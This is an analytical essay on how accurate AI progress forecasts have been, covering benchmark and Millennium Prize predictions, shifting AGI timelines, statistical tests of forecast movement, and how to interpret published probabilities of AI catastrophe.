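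In a spring 2026 LEAP survey, experts forecast the longest METR time horizon, at 80% success, that AI would reach by the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was most of the growth predicted for 2026, with more than seven months left in the year.

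The experts' median implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. That is close to METR's estimate for its whole record, but METR had already estimated a doubling time of about four months since 2023. At that pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 6.4 hours by the end of December. The typical expert apparently gave more weight to the whole record than to the trend since 2023.

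Todd says he made this mistake himself. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also didn't appreciate that when scores are low, going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and has since checked five of his forecasts.

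| Question | Todd's central forecast | What had happened by October 2026 | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Much too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Much too slow |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9 | More than 3 hours by spring 2026 | On track |
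| Work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Inside his interval |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July | Perhaps too high, but inside his interval |

His LiveCodeBench figure is higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's, presumably because it covers a different set of problems. By his count, three results were inside his intervals and two were outside, both because progress was faster than he forecast. The count is provisional because the time-horizon and revenue forecasts were not yet due, but the FrontierMath miss was already certain, since a record score cannot fall.

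Three out of five is very weak evidence about calibration. A person with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would get three or fewer right 26% of the time. LEAP often asks for quartiles. If Todd's intervals ran between his quartiles, they should have contained only half the results, and they contained slightly more. A standard 95% confidence interval for his true coverage runs from about 15% to 95%. The direction of the two misses isn't strong evidence either. If misses were equally likely to be too fast or too slow, both would be too slow a quarter of the time.

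Other groups' revenue forecasts were too low, as the benchmark forecasts were. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed that level by July. *AI 2027* forecast $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion may be the exception.

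### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous math problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025, so the list was a natural test of whether AI could do original research.

In the 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd gives their median as about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

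A median doesn't show how wide the researchers' ranges were, but a rough calculation can show how surprising the result was. If the chance of a solution was the same every year, with a median wait of 30 years, the chance of success within 21 months would be about 4%, and an 80% interval would begin in mid-2029. If researchers expected success to become more likely as AI improved, the early result should have surprised them even more.

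In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its expert panel a somewhat easier question, because AI could either solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Interpolation gives a 50% date of about 2037 or 2038, much earlier than the researchers' median but still more than a decade too late. The outcome came just before the start of the 80% interval these forecasts imply.

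| Chance by | 25th-percentile expert | Median expert | 75th-percentile expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

The experts disagreed more widely than this table shows. For 2040, a tenth gave 95% or more and another tenth gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that a team working with AI was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They also pointed to AI's olympiad gold medals. Those with low forecasts replied that olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a whole career. Many doubted that current kinds of AI could produce the new concepts such a problem seemed to require.

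Some low forecasts partly reflected the rules of the prize. The institute waits at least two years after publication before making an award, and many experts thought this made success by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible. A solution published in September 2026 can't win before September 2028, so someone who took the question to require an award could have been right to give 2027 a low probability. It's unclear how much of the panel's 10% came from this rule and how much from doubts about AI.

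One such outcome can't show that the panel was miscalibrated, but it favors the experts who gave higher probabilities. An expert who gave 50% by 2030 thought success was 2.5 times as likely as the median expert did. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel about mathematics benchmarks, gave only 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

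In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one of the panel's superforecasters said this question hadn't felt harder than the others. He said only the outcome would show how hard it was, and he expected to know more in 2030 or 2040.

### Widening the ranges or moving them

If forecasters had the right central estimates and only their ranges were too narrow, about half the results should have been slower than expected. In Steinhardt's first round and the 2022 tournament, AI beat the central forecast on seven of eight questions. If the questions were independent, a split at least that uneven toward faster progress would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the time. They were not, because better language models drove most of the results and both sets included MATH and MMLU. But the later forecasts that missed on FrontierMath,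 LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problems also predicted slower progress than occurred.

The next table shows, for four of the largest misses, how wide a symmetric range would have needed to be to include the result.

| Forecast | Level already reached | Central forecast | Result | Symmetric range needed | Move needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 7% | 12.7% | 50.3% | −25% to 50% | 38 points higher |
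| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2026 | 7% | 14% | At least 33% | −5% to 33% | 19 points higher |
| Todd's FrontierMath forecast, end of 2026 | 24% | 32% | 94% | −30% to 94% | 62 points higher |
| AI company revenue, end of 2025 | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $1.6 billion to $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion higher |

Three of the ranges include impossible negative scores, and the fourth includes a two-thirds fall in revenue. Forecasters can avoid negative scores by widening the ranges in proportion to the odds instead, but the result is hardly more useful. Todd's FrontierMath range would then run from 1.4% to 94%, although AI had already scored 24%. For the Millennium problems, a range centered on 2054 would have had to extend to 2082 to include September 2026.

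Moving a range's center can make it cover the outcome without widening it, but hindsight makes that look easier than it was. LEAP's time-horizon question is a fairer test because the information for a better forecast was available at the time. Replacing the seven-month doubling time with METR's recent figure of four months raises the central forecast from 3.4 hours to 6.4. To reach 6.4 hours, a symmetric range centered on 3.4 would have had to start at 0.4, well below the 1.5 hours AI had already achieved.

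No single adjustment would have worked for all the forecasters. The contest forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% in about 2025, but AI reached that level in 2022, in roughly a quarter of the expected time. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and AI had reached 94% more than three years before then. Anyone who responded by cutting every waiting time to a quarter would have done badly in the AI Digest survey, where the median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right and the one for SWE-bench Verified was already too high. The adjustment should depend on the group's record and the kind of question.

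Bias and overprecision are also hard to separate when results can move in only one direction. In 2021 researchers had tried few approaches on MATH, so nobody had much basis for predicting how quickly scores would rise. Since the record could not fall below 7%, a forecaster who accounted for this uncertainty would have extended the range almost entirely upward, which would also have raised its average. The MATH forecasters probably needed both a wider range and a higher average, whereas the typical LEAP expert on time horizons mainly needed to assume a faster trend.

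### Predictions that were too fast

People who make bold public predictions, by contrast, have often expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025. A few came from well-known figures in AI and most of the rest from lesser-known commentators, including one from Taylor herself. Nine were too fast, one was too slow, one was right and one was partly right. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks Amodei's prediction false "in the relevant sense", because lines of code are not a good measure of who does the work.

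Taylor notes a selection effect, since people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to say so publicly and predictions of little change rarely attract attention. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, likewise counts only one success among five settled predictions, but it also picks the loudest claims, including Musk's and Amodei's. These collections give readers reason to be wary of bold public claims, but they can't show whether forecasters as a whole expect too much.

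Most of the predictions Taylor graded also had no range or numerical probability, so nobody can tell whether they were too confident. One exception was a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. That did not happen, but the Navier–Stokes solution appeared nine months after the deadline. The forecaster's date was much closer than the researchers' median of 2054. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to foresee how fast AI would advance in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as fantasy.

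*AI 2027* is a more systematic example of overestimating progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, which means that a year of the scenario takes about 16 months. This is consistent with other forecasts having underestimated progress, since the scenario described an unusually fast future and its authors' median dates were later. But a forecaster who had responded to the surprises of 2022 by adopting the fastest available scenario would have overestimated the pace.

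AI has also affected the wider economy more slowly than it has improved on benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges in his October 2026 review that they were right. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three but underestimated AI companies' revenue by half. These results matter for AGI dates because some definitions of AGI require only that an AI can do a task, while others require that it is commercially available or has changed the economy. The benchmark record gives forecasters a reason to move their dates earlier under the first kind of definition, but much less reason under the others.

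## How can long-range forecasts be checked before they resolve?

The AI forecasts scored so far covered only a few years, while many AGI ranges extend past 2050. Researchers have tried to assess long-range forecasts early by checking the forecaster's record on shorter-range questions, asking a panel to judge the forecast, and studying how it changes as news arrives. These checks can expose some faults, but none can show whether an 80% range for AGI is wide enough.

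### What forecasters lose without feedback

It takes about twenty independent results to tell a well-calibrated forecaster from a very overconfident one. Suppose one person's 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time and another's only 50%. If we trust anyone whose intervals are right at least 14 times out of 20, we wrongly reject the first person about 9% of the time and wrongly accept the second about 6% of the time. A weather forecaster can collect twenty results in a month, but someone making ten-year forecasts one after another would need two centuries.

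The lack of resolved forecasts also makes it hard for forecasters to correct themselves. Someone whose AGI ranges are half as wide as they should be gets no sign of the error, whereas a temperature forecaster can learn how much to widen their ranges from how often they miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts and of independent checks on influential models among the field's main weaknesses.

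Old predictions show what forecasts can look like when they take decades to resolve. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. A date 20 years away is near enough to interest people and far enough away that the forecaster rarely has to answer for it. The similarity to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because only early dates could have failed by 2012, and someone who said "20 years" in 2007 could still turn out to be right.

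Before results are in, forecasters sometimes grade their forecasts against their own later opinions, which are also guesses. In April 2025 Lifland's model had a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for unknown mistakes in the model. In December he wrote in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that he was glad he had made this adjustment, since 2030 now looked closer to the truth, and he repeated this in August 2026. By November 2026 he and his co-authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027, which made the model's date look better than his adjusted one.

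### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

One shortcut is to trust the long-range forecasts of people who have done well on short-range questions. Testing this requires probabilities recorded decades ago, and few data sets have them. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster over longer horizons on topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

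This is mildly encouraging for people whose one- and two-year AI forecasts have been accurate. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Most countries don't build a nuclear bomb or change their borders in 25 years, so anyone who knows this starts with a decent forecast, whereas AGI has no such history to start from. The study also compared groups, so it doesn't show that the individuals who scored best over five years also scored best over 25.

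The 2022 tournament also tested whether accurate forecasters share a view of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. If the accurate participants had mostly given high estimates, or mostly low ones, readers would have had some reason to lean the same way. But the analysis could have missed a modest correlation, because scores on a few dozen questions depend heavily on luck. If only a tenth of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.13, which is too small to detect reliably among 169 people.

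People with excellent short-range records can also disagree widely about AGI. The tournament's superforecasters gave it about a 20% chance by 2050. A year later Samotsvety, a team of especially successful superforecasters, gave it about 28% by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. The definitions may not match exactly, ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety had studied AI more closely. Still, a reader who had decided to trust the best forecasters would not have known which of these forecasts to use.

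Short-range results can also be used to correct a long-range forecast. When Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress was slower than in their *AI 2027* scenario, they stretched the scenario's remaining dates to match. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* applies the same method to the Automated Coder, which would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The method assumes that all the relevant kinds of progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. But in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster using that result would have moved the dates earlier, rather than later as the summer's measurements implied.

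### Asking a panel for a verdict

A panel can settle questions that are too vague for a fixed test. LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then say that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported these predicted shares as the probabilities of the scenarios.

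But a share of votes differs from a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first is sure that "rapid" will lose, while the second gives it a 23% chance of winning. The second expert's best answer also depends on the scoring rule, because 23% minimizes the expected squared error and 0% minimizes the expected absolute error.

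After critics pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The numbers did not change, but under the corrected description they don't measure how confident anyone was. LEAP avoided this problem in its later AGI question by asking for the probability of a majority verdict.

Even a well-worded question of this kind can't be resolved before the event it concerns, and the panel may disagree about what has happened. The slow scenario included AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher. A researcher at the institute said that some people thought this scenario had already happened by 2025, while critics thought it too ambitious to be the slowest option. Anyone who expected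 less progress still had to choose "slow", so the answers didn't show how little progress an expert thought possible. The researcher replied that the question was never meant to cover the extremes.

A quicker approach is to reward people for predicting what others will forecast. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and colleagues found in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that people rewarded this way were about as accurate on ordinary questions as people rewarded for being right. The 2022 tournament used the method for questions too distant to score. It gives feedback within weeks, but it penalizes anyone who knows better than the panel on subjects where the whole panel could be wrong. An expert who foresaw in 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem the following year would have scored best by predicting that the panel would give it a low probability.

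### How much should a forecast move?

The third check needs no outcome at all. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the fact that rational forecasters can't expect their own probability to move in a particular direction. If they expected it to rise, they should raise it now. Let p be today's probability of an event and q tomorrow's, so that the expected value of q is p. The expected squared change is then

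E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Its expected fall from today to tomorrow is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The two are equal. Adding up the steps from time 0 to time T gives Augenblick and Rabin's result:

E[Σ(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

On average, a rational forecaster who changes their mind a lot should also become a lot more certain. Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.6.

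| Step | Squared change | Uncertainty afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.2 | | 0.16 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The squared changes add up to 0.22, and uncertainty rose by 0.08, from 0.16 to 0.24. Excess movement is the sum of the squared changes minus any fall in uncertainty, so the rise is added, giving 0.22 + 0.08 = 0.30. A rational forecaster's excess movement would average zero. The excess can come from overreacting to news or from starting out more confident than the evidence justified.

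A single forecast path is weak evidence because the equality holds only on average. A rational forecaster might stay at 0.2 until the answer arrives and then jump to 1 or 0. In the one case in five where the event happens, the squared change is 0.64 and uncertainty falls by 0.16, so the excess is 0.48. In the other four cases, the squared change is 0.04 and uncertainty again falls by 0.16, so the excess is −0.12. The excess averages zero, but one in five of these rational forecasters would show more excess than the forecaster in the table.

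A related rule limits how likely a path of forecasts is. The chance that a rational forecast of p ever rises to q is at most p/q, since otherwise its average later value would be higher than p. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore has at most a 40% chance. The fall to 0.3 has at most a 71% chance, by the same rule applied to the probability that the event won't happen, and the final rise to 0.6 has at most a 50% chance. Multiplied together, these limits mean a rational forecaster could swing this widely up to one time in seven.

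The test also misses some failures to update on evidence. According to the AI Futures Project, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has since 2001 given a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2028. His movement and change in uncertainty are both zero, so he passes the test, but he would also pass if he had ignored 25 years of evidence.

The test applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2035, and not to a median date, which should drift later as time passes without AGI. For example, someone who always thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year will move their median one year later every year, without learning anything new.

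### Metaculus from 50 years to 5

In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put AGI 50 years away, and within four years that fell to about five years. The median date then moved later for a while, and in February 2026 80,000 Hours put it at 2033, up from 2031 a year earlier. In the second half of 2026, it was back to November 2030.

Whether the large fall reveals a fault depends on how much probability forecasters in 2020 gave to early dates, which the median does not show. The forecast chance of AGI by 2033 had risen to 50% by February 2026, and the table shows three possible starting points for that rise. The last column gives the minimum excess, which assumes that the forecast rose in tiny steps.

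| Chance of AGI by 2033, as of 2020 | Highest chance that a rational forecast later reaches 50% | Minimum excess movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.06 |

The change was unremarkable if the forecasters started at 25%, but quite surprising if they started at 5%, in which case they had probably been too confident that AGI was far off.

The 10% row also shows what it would have taken for the new median to lie inside the old 80% interval, because that interval would have started in 2033. If the 2020 distribution was lognormal, with a median of 50 years and a 10% chance within 13 years, its 90th percentile was about 192 years away. Unless a forecast was lopsided toward early dates, its 80% interval would have included 2033 only if it extended past 2200.

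The comparison has another weakness because Augenblick and Rabin's result describes one person learning over time, while the membership of the Metaculus crowd kept changing. If people who expected early dates joined after ChatGPT came out, the median could have fallen sharply without anyone changing their mind.

### The AI Futures Project's changing medians

Individual records avoid that problem, and the AI Futures Project has published one for each of its two main forecasters. The table shows their median dates for AGI, as defined by the group's top-expert standard. Some early entries were reconstructed from other statements.

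| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |

Kokotajlo's largest change predates the table, when his median moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. After *AI 2027*, his median moved almost three years later and then about three years earlier. His probability of AGI by January 2029 was about 50% in April 2025 and 28% in early 2026. If it is now 70%, the excess movement is about 0.18, and a rational forecaster could make a swing that large up to 28% of the time. Part of the swing comes from the group's newer assumption of no deliberate slowdown.

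Lifland's path is more suspicious. In 2021 he gave slightly more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and by July 2022 about 20%. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies about 50% by 2036. The squared changes from 10% to 20% to 50% add up to 0.10 while uncertainty rises by 0.16, so the excess is 0.26. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% reaches 50% at most one time in five. The true figures are a little less striking because the milestones differ somewhat and he started slightly above 10%. Lifland says he discounted early dates in 2021 because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to become interested in AI safety. That correction now looks too large, or perhaps unnecessary.

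The November jump adds less to this case than its size suggests. In August Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland and colleagues now think it will probably arrive in 2027. Someone at 50% should expect large changes of mind. A single move away from 50% always reduces uncertainty by exactly as much as it adds to movement, so the jump creates no excess movement in the forecast of arrival before 2029.

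A simpler check is whether each new median fell inside the forecaster's previous 80% interval.

| Earlier forecast | Start of 80% interval | Later median | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI, December 2025 | About the start of 2027 | Mid-2029 (April 2026) | Yes |
| Kokotajlo, AGI, December 2025 | About the start of 2027 | Around the end of 2027 (November 2026) | Yes, near the early end |
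| Lifland, Automated Coder, December 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2030 (April 2026) | Yes |
| Lifland, Automated Coder, December 2025 | Mid-2027 | January 2030 (August 2026) | Yes |
| Lifland, Automated Coder, August 2026 | June 2027 | 2027 or earlier (November 2026) | On the edge or outside |

Only the early end matters here, because every later median moved earlier. The last entry is an inference. In the group's model, an Automated Coder comes before a Superhuman AI Researcher, so if Lifland expects the researcher in 2027, he should expect the coder by then too.

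Lifland's AGI forecast probably fared worse. Interpolating his August percentiles gives just under a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and AGI would have to come later. Unless AGI followed by the end of that year in more than half of those cases, his August 80% interval for AGI started after 2027. But if his current chance of AGI before 2028 is at the low end of the authors' 35–65% range, his new median is in 2028 or later and may still be inside that interval.

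News usually settles only part of a question, so a forecaster's new median should normally stay well within the old interval, even if that interval was somewhat too narrow. This makes staying inside an easy test to pass. By the p/q rule, the median should move past the early end at most one time in five. Lifland's August interval for the Automated Coder was more than 40 years long, yet within three months his median had moved to its early end or past it. The late end of the interval allowed for delays, but progress was faster than he had expected.

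The group's other adjustments in August also did little to prepare for this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the authors felt "somewhat more confident" because their modeling and evidence had improved, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than the model because its three methods agreed. Halstead instead thought the model was too sure of an early Automated Coder, so he cut its chance by January 2030 from 70% to 60% and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This extended the late end of his range, but the evidence in November favored earlier dates.

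That evidence came mainly from METR's rough estimate of Anthropic's pace. If later measurements are lower and the authors move their dates later, their excess movement will grow, strengthening the case that they overreact. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects revised dates from several others who responded to the same estimate, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

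When many forecasters update on the same piece of news, their forecast paths together provide little more than one test. Surveys, markets and models have all been responding to the same AI systems, which weakens the argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the shift toward earlier dates is more credible because independent methods agree on it. A stronger movement test would need regular probabilities for many fixed events whose news arrives separately, such as a robotics milestone, a drug approval and a change in employment. LEAP already surveys its panel every month, so it could collect these probabilities by repeating the same questions.

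## What does overconfidence mean for a single catastrophe probability?

A range of dates is overconfident if it is too narrow, but a probability of catastrophe is a single number, so it isn't obvious what would make "10%" overconfident. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 5% or 15% should act as if it were 10%, because that is the overall chance of the event.

People still give ranges for the probability of catastrophe. In October 2023, Amodei said the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization might be between 10% and 25%, according to ControlAI's collection of quotations, *AI Industry Leaders*. In September 2025 he gave a single figure, 25%, for things going "really, really badly".

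### What a range around a probability can mean

A range can describe how far a forecaster expects their estimate to move after more thought or evidence. Suppose two people both say 10%. One expects a year of safety research not to change their estimate. The other thinks the research has a one-in-four chance of raising their estimate to 25% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 5%. Both should accept the same bets today, since 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%, but the second person has more reason to pay for the research. The first person is overconfident if their estimate later swings widely.

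A range can also describe a spread across models. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. For a decision, though, the mean is the number that matters. If a forecaster gives 90% weight to a model in which the risk is 1% and 10% weight to one in which it is 50%, their overall probability of catastrophe is 5.9%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the model they think is probably wrong.

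Some people have no single number to report. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the risk of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%, but he says he is not claiming precision and uses the figure to show that the basic debates remain unresolved. If his belief is really a wide set of probabilities, it would be overconfident if the set left out plausible values, not because he reported 50%.

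Amodei's 10% to 25% could have any of these meanings. If he was predicting his future estimate, the one he gave two years later was at the top of the range, although he had changed his description of the event.

### The public estimates of autumn 2026

Several AI safety researchers gave public estimates in September and October 2026, and news reports often treated them as answers to the same question.

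| Person | Date | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 9 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | September 14 | AI takeover | None given | About one in three |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Reported September 29 | AI leads to human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Irving | October 3 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None given | About 50% |
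| Turner | October 23 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | One in three |

Hubinger's figure comes from a post quoted by Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Hubinger put the chance at "more than" 10%, a lower limit compatible with 11% or 60%, but the headline dropped the "more than". He considers the risk from existing models low, so his estimate depends on what companies build next. Nanda also gave a lower limit, in a video described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and called even 10% "ridiculously high". His estimate has no time period, so it can't be compared directly with Hubinger's.

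In September, Turner gave a probability for AI takeover, and in October he gave the same number for AI killing humanity within ten years. Unless he had become more worried in between, the October number should have been lower, because AI would presumably have to take over before killing humanity, but it could also take over later or leave people alive. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* reports that he described the October figure as an intuitive judgment based on experience, not the output of a model. A probability that stays the same when the event becomes narrower is probably rough.

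Turner also said that the outcome "depends on what we do next", so his estimate is partly a forecast of how companies and governments will respond. A treaty could justify lowering an estimate from one in three to one in ten, even if the original was reasonable.

Ten years of survival would do little to show whose estimate of extinction risk was right. Someone who gives a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period gives survival a 67% probability, and someone who gives 0.1% gives survival 99.9%. Survival would favor the second estimate by only about 1.5 to 1. If the first estimate were 10%, the ratio would be about 1.1 to 1.

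### Less confident in which direction?

Making a forecast less confident could mean moving it toward 50%, where a yes-or-no forecast is least certain, or toward a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. If the base rate is below 3%, both corrections lower a forecast of 90%. But moving a forecast of 3% toward 50% raises it, while moving it toward the base rate lowers it.

A standard way to move toward 50% is to shrink the log-odds,

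L = ln[p / (1 − p)],

which is zero at 50% and grows without limit toward 0% and 100%. Halving L is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9, whose square root is 3, which corresponds to 75%. Moving halfway to a base rate means averaging the forecast's log-odds with those of the base rate, for which the table uses 0.1% as an example.

| Original forecast | Log-odds halved | Halfway to a base rate of 0.1% |
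|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 25% | 1% |
| One in three | 41% | 2% |
| 90% | 75% | 9% |

A forecaster at 10% who agrees to be less confident could therefore end up at 25% or at 1%.

When an estimate is moved toward 50% to correct for overconfidence, the result depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone gives 3% to each of four catastrophes that can't happen together. Halving the log-odds raises each to 15%, for a total of 60%. If the same person treats them as a single event with a 12% chance, the same correction raises it only to 27%.

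A base rate requires a set of similar events, and people disagree about which events are similar. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that we can't use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A trend fitted to past deaths caused by AI would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that it would describe current AI and not the future systems that people worry about. Shrinking an estimate toward 0.1% therefore assumes that AI resembles technologies that didn't kill everyone.

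### What the calibration data support

Moving an estimate toward 50% fits the usual finding of overconfidence on two-option questions, where people who say they are 90% sure are right less than 90% of the time. How far to move it depends on the group. In the geopolitical tournament described in the first section, confidence exceeded accuracy by only three percentage points on average. Halving the log-odds would have been far too large a correction for most of those forecasters, since it lowers a 90% forecast by 15 points.

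Using base rates also has support, since the training course that halved overconfidence in that tournament taught people to use them, among other things. But a forecaster who assumed that the future would resemble the past would have predicted AI test scores badly, so base rates may be a poor guide to AI.

The interval experiments suggest that small probabilities should be raised, but they apply poorly to a specific catastrophe. Alpert and Raiffa's students in effect gave a 2% chance to values outside their ranges, yet the true values fell there as often as 39% of the time. Halving the log-odds would have raised that 2% only to 12.5%. But the 2% covered every value outside a student's range, whereas a forecaster who gives extinction a 0.1% chance is judging one specific event, and most specific dramatic events don't happen.

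There is almost no direct evidence on the accuracy of very small probabilities. The geopolitical tournament had 344 questions. Even if a forecaster had accurately given 0.1% to every question, the expected number of events would have been about 0.3, so seeing none would not have shown whether the true probability was 0.1% or 0.01%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, a tournament would need about 3,000 independent questions if each event had a probability of 0.1%, and about three million if each had a probability of one in a million.

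Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary track records can't reveal forecasters who overestimate rare risks. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under logarithmic scoring. It would take about a trillion with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

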